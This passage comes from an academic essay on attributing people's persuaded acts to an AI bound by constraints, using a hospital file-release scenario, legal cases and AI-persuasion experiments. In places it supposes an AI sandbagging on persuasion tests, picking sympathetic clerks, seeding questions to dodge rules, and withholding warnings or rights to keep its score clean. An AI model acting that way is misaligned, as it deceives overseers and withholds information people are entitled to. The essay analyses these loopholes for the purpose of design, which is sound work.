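Under an absolute constraint, the sliding rule becomes a threshold rule, because any penalty that Barrington's rounding doesn't reduce to zero rules a message out. It therefore has the same kind of sudden jump that makes the threshold rule look less fair. A score of −0.4 forbids a message as firmly as −0.6. The size of the penalty matters only in the rare case where the AI has no option that scores zero.

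The sliding rule therefore has a cut-off that nobody chose. With the invented figures above, the penalty rounds to zero until the AI's advantage reaches about 7 points. If the designers rounded to the nearest 0.01, the cut-off would fall below 1 point, even if their view of how much persuasion is too much stayed the same. The cut-off also depends on how much the message raises the chance of release. A message that adds only 10 points carries no penalty unless the AI's advantage is at least 25 points.

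Fractional responsibility makes more sense for an ordinary constraint, which the AI may break for a large enough benefit, because half the responsibility can mean that the AI needs half as good a reason. For an absolute constraint, it would be better to scale the safeguards instead of the responsibility. The law does roughly this. Lange's fiduciary either has the duties or doesn't, but must do more to fulfil them as reliance grows, and in *Etridge* a more damaging transaction needs a more convincing explanation. A designer could similarly require a short delay before a minor act and much longer scrutiny before a grave one, and treat the AI as fully responsible whenever the safeguard was missing.

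### Measuring how persuasive the AI is

Both rules that use *a* need a number for it, but no single number fits every issue and listener. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argue for policy positions in text conversations. The AI's average advantage ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues. It was 7.0 points with listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 with those who knew more. It was smaller still with people who already leaned towards the position, perhaps partly because they had less room to move further towards it.

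A cut-off of 5 points would therefore make the AI responsible for persuading people on some topics and not on others. An AI could also exploit the cut-off by choosing whom to persuade. If Dana is devoted to medical research, a human could persuade her too, so the AI may have little advantage. An AI that wanted the file could stay under the cut-off by looking for the clerk most sympathetic to the researchers, who is also the clerk most likely to send it.

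The AI could also understate its skill at persuasion. Under either rule, a system that argues badly in testing gets more freedom afterwards, so a badly motivated AI has a reason to argue badly. Its developer would benefit too. Even an honest report from the AI might be wrong. Cheong and colleagues cite evidence that language models express high confidence in wrong answers, and that leading models underestimate how much computing a task will take.

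Outside testing helps with the developer's motive. Lange proposes that when a developer says it cannot afford to monitor for harm, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should check the claim, with access to its data and the authority to publish their findings. The same reviewers could measure persuasive advantage, but they can't make an AI try its hardest on the tests. They could compare its test results with what happens at the hospital. If clerks give in to it more often than the tests predicted, the tests were wrong, but some of the files will already be gone by the time the reviewers find this out.

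The judges in *Etridge* faced a similar choice between measuring influence case by case and assuming it. They had to decide when a bank should take precautions before accepting a wife's guarantee. The Court of Appeal had held that a bank needed to act only if it knew that the couple lived together or that this particular wife placed implicit trust in her husband over money. The House of Lords rejected this test because banks needed one that was "simple and clear and easy to apply". It held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The judges deliberately set this bar much lower than the one for proving undue influence in court. The low bar placed little burden on banks, since it only required them to take precautions.

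This is a good argument for the presumption rule over the other two. If the designers assume that the AI is the stronger persuader, the AI gains nothing by hiding its strength, and nobody has to work out how much more persuasive it is than a particular clerk on a particular subject.

### The best adviser under the tightest rule

People seek out advisers who know more than they do, and act on the advice for that reason. An AI that gets better at finding the relevant facts will give more useful answers and usually change more minds. Under the threshold and sliding rules, each such improvement makes the AI responsible for more of its listeners' acts. The AI Dana has most reason to consult would therefore face the tightest restrictions, while a badly informed one could stay below the cut-off and campaign freely.

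Defenders of these rules can reply that testers can measure persuasive skill separately from knowledge. Testers could give the AI and a skilled human the same sheet of verified facts about the research study, let each talk to similar clerks, and count only the remaining gap in how persuasive they were. An AI that did better merely because it knew more would no longer be treated as the much stronger persuader.

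In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it persuaded people. Once the researchers controlled for that number, the difference between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from how much information it supplied. If testers subtracted the effect of supplying information, an AI that could persuade almost anyone might show hardly any measured advantage over humans, and the rule would not apply to the systems it was written for.

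But an AI can gain an advantage by making many claims without knowing anything useful. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart. Testers could check the AI's claims to distinguish a well-informed adviser from a fluent but inaccurate one. That would enforce a rule about accuracy, though, and the rule wouldn't cover (B), where everything the AI tells Dana is true.

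The reply may be stronger where the outcome is an act. The analysis of factual claims concerned people's opinions about policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at moving people to political action. If other skills, such as getting Dana to commit to a small step first, matter more in getting her to press "send", testers might be able to isolate them. The analysis also compared conversations that differed in more ways than the number of claims, so it can't show that the claims alone explain the differences in persuasion.

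### Disclosure, time and independent advice

The presumption rule avoids this difficulty because it does not penalise the AI for knowing things. The AI may tell Dana as much as it likes, as long as she also gets the three safeguards. The rule's success therefore depends on how well those safeguards work.

Disclosure alone probably does little. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Telling Dana that the AI is writing because it wants the file sent discloses more and might make her warier, but the labelling research doesn't show that it would.

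There is better evidence that the AI's influence fades with time, though over a much longer period than a hospital would want to wait. Five to ten months after the conversations, its effect on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rule that made Dana wait until the next morning would rely on the effect fading overnight, which this study didn't measure.

That leaves independent advice, but the wives' experience in *Etridge* suggests that it can be inadequate. Their lawyers told the court that the advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew this, and that the system was a charade. Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals, and he responded by setting a "core minimum" for solicitors. The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and explain the documents and what she could lose by signing them.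 The solicitor must also tell her how serious the risks are, make clear that the decision is hers alone, and check that she wants to go ahead.

For Dana, this could mean talking with a records officer who has not discussed the study with the AI. The officer would explain what the missing consent means for the patient and for Dana's job, and remind her that she can refuse. The hospital's system could hold the file until the officer confirmed that they had talked. Like the bank's precautions, this would make it less likely that anyone wronged Dana, but it would not reveal whether anyone had.

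Developers and hospitals would have reasons to keep the safeguards minimal. *Etridge* allowed the husband's own solicitor to advise the wife if there was no conflict of interest, partly because a separate solicitor would cost more. A hospital might use the same argument to let a second copy of the AI give the advice, though a copy with the same training and mission is hardly independent. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, warns that providers can make users approve an agent's actions afterwards and so present a harmful outcome as the user's own decision. An AI that can persuade Dana to send a file can probably also persuade her to tick a box saying she has taken advice.

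A deeper problem is that even perfect safeguards would protect only the person being persuaded. Lord Nicholls insisted that independent advice does not mean independent approval. The solicitor may tell the wife that the guarantee is a terrible idea, and she may sign it anyway, because the house is hers to risk. If Dana hears out the records officer and sends the file anyway, the presumption rule treats the release as hers alone. But the file was never hers to give away, and the safeguards do nothing for the patient. If the hospital instead required the records officer's approval, Dana could not release the file on her own, but the AI could try to persuade the officer too.

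The presumption rule fits much better where the person is entitled to do what the AI may not, such as when the records manager deletes duplicates. The lawyers' version of attribution and the duty not to instigate both let the AI suggest deletions to her. If she trusts it completely and it is a far better arguer than she is, she may soon be deleting whatever it proposes, which in practice gives the AI her power to delete. She resembles the wives in *Etridge*, who had every right to sign but may not really have been deciding. A rule that counted unusual deletions as the AI's own, unless she had been told what it wanted and had discussed it with someone else, would cover those cases without affecting routine deletions of duplicates. For Dana's file, an unconditional duty not to instigate remains the better rule, and it applies to weak persuaders as well as strong ones.

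### Making the AI a weaker persuader

Designers could also reduce the imbalance and leave responsibility as it is. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI restricted to human message lengths and writing speeds did no better than debaters they had coached. A hospital could impose the same limits whenever its AI discusses something its constraints forbid. It would not have to measure the AI's advantage over Dana in particular, and engineers can check a word count far more easily than a motive.

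Fiduciary law suggests where such a limit belongs. Lange explains that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, neutralise it if not, and give up the activity if neither will work. For the hospital's AI, path-specific objectives are meant to eliminate the conflict by removing its reward for getting the file released. A cap on length and speed would at most neutralise the conflict, because the AI would still aim to get the file released and would only be worse at it. If the AI still gets files released, the remaining option is to stop it from raising the subject with clerks.

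One drawback of the cap is that people who talked to the restricted AI rated their learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who talked to the unrestricted one. A fifty-word limit might be harmless when the AI is trying to persuade Dana to do something, but dangerous when she needs to know how two drugs interact. Designers would want to apply the limit only to persuasion, but the system would then have to distinguish persuasion from explanation, and in (B) the two consist of the same true sentences. A cap based on subject is easier to apply. It could cover every conversation about releasing files, including those in which Dana only wants the rules explained.

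An AI that is only as persuasive as a champion debater still has advantages over Dana. The restricted AI was still a good persuader, and Stringer needed only ordinary human skill to get Omar to kill. A human campaigner also gets tired and has only so many colleagues, while an AI limited to fifty words at a time can write to every clerk in the hospital at once and start again the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A useful limit would therefore have to cover how many people the AI approaches about a forbidden act and how often it returns to the subject after someone has said no.

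## What attribution would do to honest advice

Limits on what an AI may say about a forbidden act can withhold information from people who need it for good reasons. Attribution can do the same, even if nobody has restricted the subject or length of the AI's answers. If a listener's act would count against the AI, and the truth makes that act more likely, the AI has a reason to leave out some of the truth.

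### A warning read by a million people

Suppose a health service asks an AI to write a public notice about two common medicines that are dangerous together. The AI is under an absolute constraint against poisoning other people. To use invented figures, a million people will read the notice, and ten who would not otherwise have poisoned anyone will use what they learn to do so. Without a notice, 200 other people will take the two medicines together by mistake and be seriously harmed. A notice that names the medicines would prevent all 200 accidents. A vague notice that tells readers to check with a pharmacist before combining any medicines would teach the poisoners nothing, but it would prevent only 20 of the accidents.

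Under the foresight version of attribution, the AI counts the acts that it expects its words to make substantially more likely. The notice hardly changes what any one reader is likely to do, but it makes it almost certain that somebody among the million will poison someone. An AI that scores the notice as a whole would go through these steps:

1. It forecasts what readers will do after each possible notice.
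2. It scores −1 for each poisoning it expects to induce, so naming the medicines scores −10. The vague notice and no notice both score zero.
3. It rules out naming the medicines, because under an absolute constraint no benefit can make up for a worse score.
4. It uses ordinary value to choose between the two options that are left, and publishes the vague notice because that prevents 20 accidents.

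The other 180 people come to harm. The AI counts their accidents only as a loss of ordinary value, because it poisons nobody by keeping quiet. It would make the same choice if 200,000 people were at risk.

| Notice | Poisonings by readers | Accidents | Foresight score | Aim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the medicines | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Says to ask a pharmacist | 0 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| No notice | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

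Under the aim version, the AI counts only what it set out to bring about. It would write the same notice if it expected no poisonings, so all three options score zero and it chooses between them on ordinary value. It still weighs the ten poisonings, along with the accidents. It names the medicines because ten people harmed is better than 180. If it expected naming them to lead to 300 poisonings, it would choose the vague notice.

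Part of the trouble comes from making the constraint absolute. If it were not absolute, an AI could use the foresight version and still name the medicines, as long as it did not treat one poisoning by a reader as worse than 18 accidents.

The foresight version also treats the same sentence differently depending on how many people hear it at once. If a million people ask the AI about the medicines in private, each answer adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a poisoning. That scores −0.00001, which rounds to zero, so the AI may answer each person privately even though it may not tell them all at once. Designers might close this gap by having the AI keep a running total, as they would want if it were writing to thirty clerks about the same file. But after 5,000 answers the total would reach −0.05, and from about that point it would round to −0.1. The AI would then have to refuse everyone else, after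 helping 5,000 people and preventing about one accident.

### Protecting a record and managing a choice

The lost warning is an example of a chilling effect, in which speakers withhold legitimate speech because they fear being held responsible for its results. Scoring an AI on what its readers do can have the same effect even if the AI feels no fear. It may withhold the warning to keep its own record clean, even if it expects 999,990 of its readers to use it well.

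Informational paternalism means withholding truth from a competent person because of what they might choose to do with it. Suppose a hospital forbids its AI to discharge patients against medical advice, and a patient who has the legal right to leave asks whether he can. If the truth would raise the chance that he leaves from 20% to 70%, and his leaving counts as a discharge by the AI, then the truthful answer scores −0.5 and the AI may not give it. The AI is protecting its score, but a competent adult still stays in the hospital because he doesn't know his rights.

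These problems need different remedies. Designers could limit attribution to acts that the person is not entitled to do, as the rule for lawyers does. That would let the AI answer the patient, but it would not help the million readers. Nobody is entitled to poison anyone, so the acts of ten readers would still count against the AI and keep it from warning the rest. An AI can also be paternalistic without any attribution rule. If the hospital rewarded its AI for keeping patients in treatment, the AI would have a reason to be vague about their right to leave, whatever its constraints.

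### The risk that Mrs Montgomery did not hear about

Doctors, too, have withheld facts because of what patients would do with them. Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) gave the UK Supreme Court's main judgment on one such case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Women with diabetes tend to have larger babies, and there was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis.

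Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this. She thought the chance of grave injury to the baby was very small. She testified that if she told patients about such risks, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she believed was not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and it took 12 minutes to deliver him after his head appeared. The lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

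The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable patient in the same situation, or if the doctor knows or should know that it would matter to this particular patient. Dr McLellan's belief that patients would change their minds therefore counted against her, because it helped show that the risk was material and that Mrs Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean if she had known about it.

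The foresight version of attribution reverses this test. It penalizes a message by how much the message changes the chance of the act, so the penalty is largest for the facts that matter most to the decision. If the patient wants to leave, the AI could tell him the visiting hours but not that he is allowed to go.

Kerr and Reed allowed doctors to give their opinions. Once her patient knew the considerations on both sides, Dr McLellan could have explained why she thought a vaginal birth medically preferable. The hospital's AI could likewise tell the patient that he is free to leave and then explain why leaving would be unwise. It would be openly trying to influence a decision that remains his.

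The court left doctors a "therapeutic exception", which lets them withhold information about a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. Emma Cave writes in *The ill-informed* that this seems to conflict with the court's commitment to autonomy. But the exception is narrow, and Kerr and Reed said that doctors may not use it to prevent a choice merely because they consider it unwise. Lady Hale, who agreed with them, doubted that Dr McLellan's view was purely medical, and thought it looked like a judgment that vaginal birth was in some way morally preferable.

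*Montgomery* rests on a patient's right to decide what happens to her own body. Dana has no similar right over a patient's file, so the judgment is a poor argument for telling her whatever might encourage her to send it. It is relevant to attribution when the listener is entitled to choose, and the foresight version makes no exception for such choices.

### When giving reasons is paternalistic

Speaking up can also be paternalistic. The philosopher George Tsai argues that this is true even of rational persuasion, which is commonly assumed never to be paternalistic. Galley (2026) recounts his main example in *The Ethics of Persuasion*. Claire has another month to choose between offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, expects her to choose badly, and that same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials to get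 her to choose law. He is not open to hearing that he is wrong.

Tsai considers Peter's conduct paternalistic because Peter distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh the evidence for her own good, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on deliberation that she should have been able to do for herself. A hospital's AI would act similarly if, on the evening of a patient's diagnosis, it sent her forty pages in favour of an operation that she had a month to think about.

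Tsai's objection concerns how and when someone gives reasons, and it applies whatever Claire chooses. It therefore supports rules about the AI's methods more than it supports attribution. It also barely applies to variant (B), in which the AI volunteers facts to get Dana to release the file, because that AI is pursuing the research team's interests rather than Dana's.

Galley replies that each of Tsai's conditions is a matter of degree. Peter would have done much less wrong if he had sent Claire one article she might have missed, made clear that the decision was hers and listened to her answer. Galley is more worried about people who say nothing. In his example, a professor, David, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who believes the government has falsified vaccine science. He has the relevant evidence with him for a lecture, but he decides that she is a lost cause and keeps it to himself.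 Galley thinks this treats her paternalistically, because David acts on his own low estimate of her reasoning instead of giving her a chance to use it.

David's reason for silence is almost the reverse of Dr McLellan's. He thinks the evidence would have no effect on Rebecca, whereas Dr McLellan thought it would change nearly every patient's mind. The foresight version gives an AI Dr McLellan's reason, so the case for hiding a fact from people gets stronger the more reliably they respond to it.

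An AI that withholds something can at least say so. Galley draws on an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which a woman refuses to help a friend with carpentry because she thinks he depends too much on others. Shiffrin considers it paternalistic if the woman simply refuses, but not if she first explains her reasons and persuades him to do the work himself. If the hospital's AI tells a patient that it will not discuss discharge, he can ask a nurse, but if it leaves out the crucial fact from an answer that seems complete, he may not know that there is anything to ask. He may even conclude that he has to stay, in which case the AI has misled him to obey its attribution rule.

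*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, argues that the wrong lies in persuading people against their will. That suggests finding out how much the person wants to hear. Under *Montgomery*, too, patients may decline to hear about risks, and a doctor does not fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". An AI could tell the patient with the new diagnosis that there is evidence for and against the operation and let her decide when to look at it, so it would not need to predict her choice.

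### How strong the evidence is

The testimony in *Montgomery* shows that paternalistic silence happens. Dr McLellan described it as her regular practice, and Gerald Mason, an expert witness for the health board, considered it reasonable because a serious outcome for the baby was so unlikely. Both thought most women would request a caesarean if warned. The lower courts found no negligence because they accepted that responsible doctors could have chosen not to mention the risk. But this was one dispute about one complication, so it cannot show how often doctors withheld risks or how many patients were harmed as a result.

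The case is weaker evidence of a chilling effect, since Dr McLellan did not say that she kept quiet to avoid a lawsuit. Defensive medicine, in which doctors choose care partly to protect themselves from legal claims, would be a closer parallel. The judges considered the objection that a duty to disclose risks would encourage defensive practices and more litigation. They argued, without measured evidence, that patients who know the risks and take responsibility for their choice may be less inclined to sue.

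Even good measurements of defensive medicine would be a poor guide to how attribution would affect an AI's advice. A doctor worried about blame can order another test or add another warning, but attribution penalises the AI for what it tells people, so it protects itself by telling them less.

Tests of whether AI models refuse harmless requests are closer in subject. Researchers typically ask questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count the refusals. A model that refuses has misread the question. The AI that writes the vague notice about medicines understands the request and knows that nearly all its readers are harmless, but it withholds the names because of the other ten. It could answer every question in such a test and still write that notice, and researchers counting refusals would record the notice as a helpful answer.

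So neither kind of study tests an attribution rule directly. A direct test would compare copies of a model that differed only in whether they counted induced acts as their own, and under which version of the rule. Pharmacists could check which important facts each copy left out of its safety advice. Researchers would also have to put the copies in Dana's hospital, or a simulation of it, to see whether the loss of advice came with fewer attempts to get files released.

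### Explaining consequences without counselling a crime

Lawyers have to advise people who may be planning to break the law. Rule 1.2(d) of the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, which uses the American Bar Association's model wording, bars a lawyer from counseling or helping a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may still discuss the legal consequences of any course of action the client proposes. According to the official comment, the lawyer can give an honest opinion about the likely consequences, and does not become a party to a crime merely because the client uses the advice to commit it. The lawyer may not recommend ways to commit a crime "with impunity".

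Under a similar rule, the AI could tell Dana that sending the file without consent would help the researchers, breach the patient's confidence and perhaps get Dana fired. It could not recommend sending the file or suggest how to hide it. It could also publish the full notice about the medicines. The lawyer's prohibition applies only when the lawyer knows what a client is doing, and an AI that forecasts that ten unidentified readers in a million will misuse a warning doesn't know what any particular reader will do.

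Lawyers cannot escape the rule by deliberately ignoring the facts. Under the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020), knowledge can include wilful blindness, and a lawyer must inquire further when known facts make it highly probable that a client wants help with a crime or fraud. But lawyers need not resolve "all doubts" about a client, according to an ABA opinion reported by Bloomberg Law. An AI that followed this approach would ask Dana about consent if she mentioned sending a patient's file to outsiders, but it would not question everyone who asked about two medicines.

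Lawyers have also worried about a chilling effect. According to a document published by the Colorado Judicial Branch, the ABA adopted a duty to inquire over significant opposition. Opponents feared that it would take time and money, damage clients' trust and expose lawyers to more discipline. These were predictions about a rule that no state was known to have adopted when the document was written.

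An AI could use this loophole to encourage someone under the guise of analysis. Suppose Dana asks what would happen if she sent the file. The AI replies, truthfully, that the hospital rarely checks outgoing email and has never dismissed anyone for helping researchers. Both statements describe likely consequences without recommending anything, but together they may persuade her to send it. Engineers could test for this by asking the AI the same question about a file that is useless to its mission. If it mentions the lax checks only when it would gain from the release, it is using the permission to explain consequences as a cover for persuasion. The permission therefore works best alongside the aim version or a duty not to instigate, neither of which should apply to consequences the AI would have described anyway.

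If a lawyer discovers that a client is using her help in a crime, she must withdraw. Sometimes she must also give notice of her withdrawal and disown a document she prepared. An AI could similarly stop advising Dana and tell her that it no longer stands by its summary, without locking her out of her account.

### Advisers who know what will follow

Dennis Thompson's *The Responsibility of Advisers* (2004) begins with the ministers of Chinese emperors, who are said to have risked being pickled in brine when the emperor's decisions went wrong. Today, people commonly assume that government advisers bear no responsibility for decisions based on their advice, unless they deceived the official or did something else wrong that the official could not have been expected to allow for.

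Thompson criticises three ways of defending this assumption, which appeal to causation, intention and the adviser's role. He thinks each one treats a single feature of advising as the only test of responsibility. An AI could use all three by arguing that Dana made the decision, that it did not want the file released, and that answering questions is its job.

The aim version is open to this criticism because it makes intention the only test. Suppose a clerk tells the AI that he is stealing patients' files to sell, and asks which ones contain the details buyers want. The AI has no interest in the sale and answers because it answers everything. Under the aim version, it has not broken its constraint. Rule 1.2(d) covers the case because the clerk has told the AI what he is doing. Adding a ban on knowingly helping a particular person commit the forbidden act would close this gap without making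 the AI responsible for what some unknown reader among a million does.

Thompson's *Restoring Responsibility*, the collection that includes the essay on advisers, uses a broad test under which people are responsible for outcomes in so far as they cause them and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. If the AI's notice helps to cause ten poisonings that the AI foresaw, this test seems to make the AI responsible for them. But Thompson asks officials to acknowledge their part in a decision and justify it to the people it significantly affects. The health service could do that by explaining that the vague notice would have left 180 people harmed, and by accepting its share of responsibility for the ten poisonings.

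If the poisonings count as the AI's own acts, an absolute constraint does not allow such a justification. A rule that allowed induced acts when the AI could justify them would permit the warning about the medicines again, but it would also let the AI argue that a study's benefits justified talking Dana into sending the file. Absolute constraints exist to prevent that kind of weighing. Designers could accept the justification when the forbidden act is a side effect of honest information and reject it when the AI was trying to get someone to commit the act.

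Thompson deals with only one kind of adviser because he suspects that any general theory will have to come from studying different kinds separately. Different kinds of AI adviser may also need separate study. A public health service that cannot know its readers has a better case for relying on the aim version alone than a hospital assistant that talks to the same clerk every day and can see which files she is opening.

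### Exempting answers to questions

A simpler remedy would be to exempt truthful answers to questions. If the AI truthfully answered Dana's question about whether the file would help the team, that answer would not count against it, whatever she did next. This exemption seems respectful, since she asked, and it is easier to check than a motive.

British law once gave patients similar protection, and *Montgomery* shows how it failed. Under an earlier House of Lords decision, courts generally let the medical profession decide which risks a doctor should volunteer. One judge in that case added that a doctor must answer a patient's specific questions truthfully and as fully as the patient requires. Dr McLellan said she would have explained the danger if Mrs Montgomery had asked about exact risks. Mrs Montgomery had told her more than once she was worried about the baby's size, but the trial judge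 decided this was not a specific enough question.

Kerr and Reed called the importance given to patients' questions "profoundly unsatisfactory". Patients who know least about a risk most need the information but are least able to ask for it. Under the rule, courts must also distinguish asking a question from expressing a worry, and the rule takes no account of how intimidated many patients feel.

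The exemption would work even worse for the notice about medicines. Few of the 200 people heading for an accident would think to ask, because they do not know the combination is dangerous, whereas a would-be poisoner knows exactly what to ask. An AI that could give the full facts only when asked would help the ten would-be poisoners more than the 200.

The exemption would also allow the AI to campaign again, by getting people to ask it questions. While helping Dana with a routine form, it could mention that a research team is held up by one missing file, then wait for her to ask which one. Everything it said afterwards would be a truthful answer. It could also say much more than she asked for, as an enthusiastic adviser might without any plan. To prevent this, engineers would have to examine why the AI made the first remark and how much of the answer Dana had asked for, so the exemption would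 lose much of its simplicity.

Whether the person asked is still useful evidence. If Dana raises the subject and the AI gives her a short, complete answer, there is less reason to suspect a campaign to persuade her than if it writes to her unprompted. Designers could count her question in the AI's favour without excusing every answer or treating unrequested warnings as suspect.

### Counting silence as influence

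The foresight version favours silence because it scores silence as zero and compares each message with that. Designers could remove this advantage by also holding the AI responsible for what follows from its silence. For the notice about medicines, an accident that a clear warning would have prevented would then count as much as a poisoning. Naming the medicines would score −10, the vague notice −180 and no notice −200, so the AI would name the medicines.

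But this would remove the constraint along with the bias. Suppose the careless employee is about to release five files, and the AI can prevent it only by releasing one itself. Standing by would score −5 and releasing the one file −1, so the AI would have to release it. It would also have to lie to Dana if a lie were the only way to stop the other five from going out. In general, the AI would have to do what the constraint forbade whenever it expected that to prevent more of the same. It would also have to police the staff again.

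A duty to warn can be much narrower. Doctors must disclose material risks to their own patients, not to everyone whom a warning might help. The hospital's AI could have a similar duty to people who rely on it. If Dana was about to send a file in the mistaken belief that the patient had consented, the AI would have to tell her, but it would have no duty to stop her by other means. Designers would still have to specify what the AI should do when a warning is likely to lead someone else to commit a forbidden act. If the duty to warn and the ban on forbidden acts are both absolute, and the foresight version applies, the AI may have no way to obey both.

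The aim version avoids that conflict because it does not penalise the AI for how other people use an honest warning. It needs only a small addition, which is to count silence that the AI chooses in order to get the forbidden act done. Suppose the AI notices that Dana has mistaken an old consent form for a current one, and says nothing because it wants the file to go out. The addition would make the release count as the AI's own act, just as it would if the AI had lied to her. It would not cover an AI that left out the correction to keep its answer short, so the duty to warn would still be needed.

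## How strongly AI moves people to act, and whether an act can be traced to it

Several rules for persuaded acts depend on facts about persuasion. The foresight version of attribution requires an AI to estimate how much its message raises the chance that Dana sends a patient's file, and the causation version requires someone to work out whether she would have sent it anyway. Experiments now show fairly well how much AI can change what a large group of people does, but they are far less useful for deciding whether it changed what one person did.

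### AI against debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was human. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

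| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations on the job | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | International competition, plus about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
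| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 further hours studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but the rise in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No human's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

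Severe limits on length and speed erased the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI normally replied within a second, in messages averaging 294 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Under the limits, it waited 92 seconds before sending messages of about 55 words, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation.

The fourth experiment measured an act, giving money to charity. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give some of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%. The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more.

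About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers any longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated. This result is more reassuring about lasting changes of opinion than about Dana's case, because she needs to be persuaded only long enough to send an email.

### Signing a petition

Giving a pound to Save the Children is a small and uncontroversial act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested acts with more political weight. AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. They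 could give up at any point. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI and then got the same chance to sign.

The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

The AI had less effect on other acts. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI donated 4.9% more of their bonus to the organisation. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, but they made only 2.3 more clicks, and this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition. These measures have no common scale, but the results fit the ordinary expectation that people are easier to persuade when an act takes little money or effort.

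The researchers also tested whether conversations that increased support for the petition more also produced more signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

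With so few conditions, these correlations are imprecise. A rough calculation puts the true value for the eight strategies anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The correlations also compare types of conversation, so they do not show that the individuals who changed their minds failed to sign. Stronger evidence comes from what the AI talked about. In the first experiment, instructing it to give facts about the issue moved support for the petition almost three times as much as other persuasive instructions did, yet had about the same effect on signing. In the second, the same approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures:

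| Strategy | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of the strategies, as the AI saw fit | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how they would sign | 21.2 |
| Leading people through a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

### Whether people acted on reasons

These results are relevant to Scanlon's early argument that people make an act their own by acting on reasons they have judged good enough. If the AI had persuaded people mainly by giving them reasons, the conversations that taught people most should have produced the most signatures. But how much people said they had learned was unrelated to the change in signing, though it was strongly related to the change in their attitudes.

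Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing someone's mind and getting them to act on it are different processes. In a further analysis of the petition experiments, they found that attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. If a woman who has long wanted more protection for trees signs when an AI raises the subject, the AI has got her to act on reasons she already had, without overriding her judgement. Arguably, her signature expresses her values better than a convert's signature expresses theirs.

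But the AI still made the difference, and apparently not by giving her a better reason. Getting someone to agree to increasingly large commitments is closer to managing her, in Strawson's sense, than to arguing with her. The researchers had also told the AI to hide that it was trying to persuade people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that test, even the conversations full of facts were partly manipulative, because people could not inspect the AI's reason for talking to them.

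None of this shows that the signers were unfree. If the AI discouraged nobody from signing, a rise of 19.7 points means that about four in five people did what they would have done without it. But even if the signers chose freely, that wouldn't settle whose constraint the signature should count against, since Stringer could predict Omar's free choice well enough to use it.

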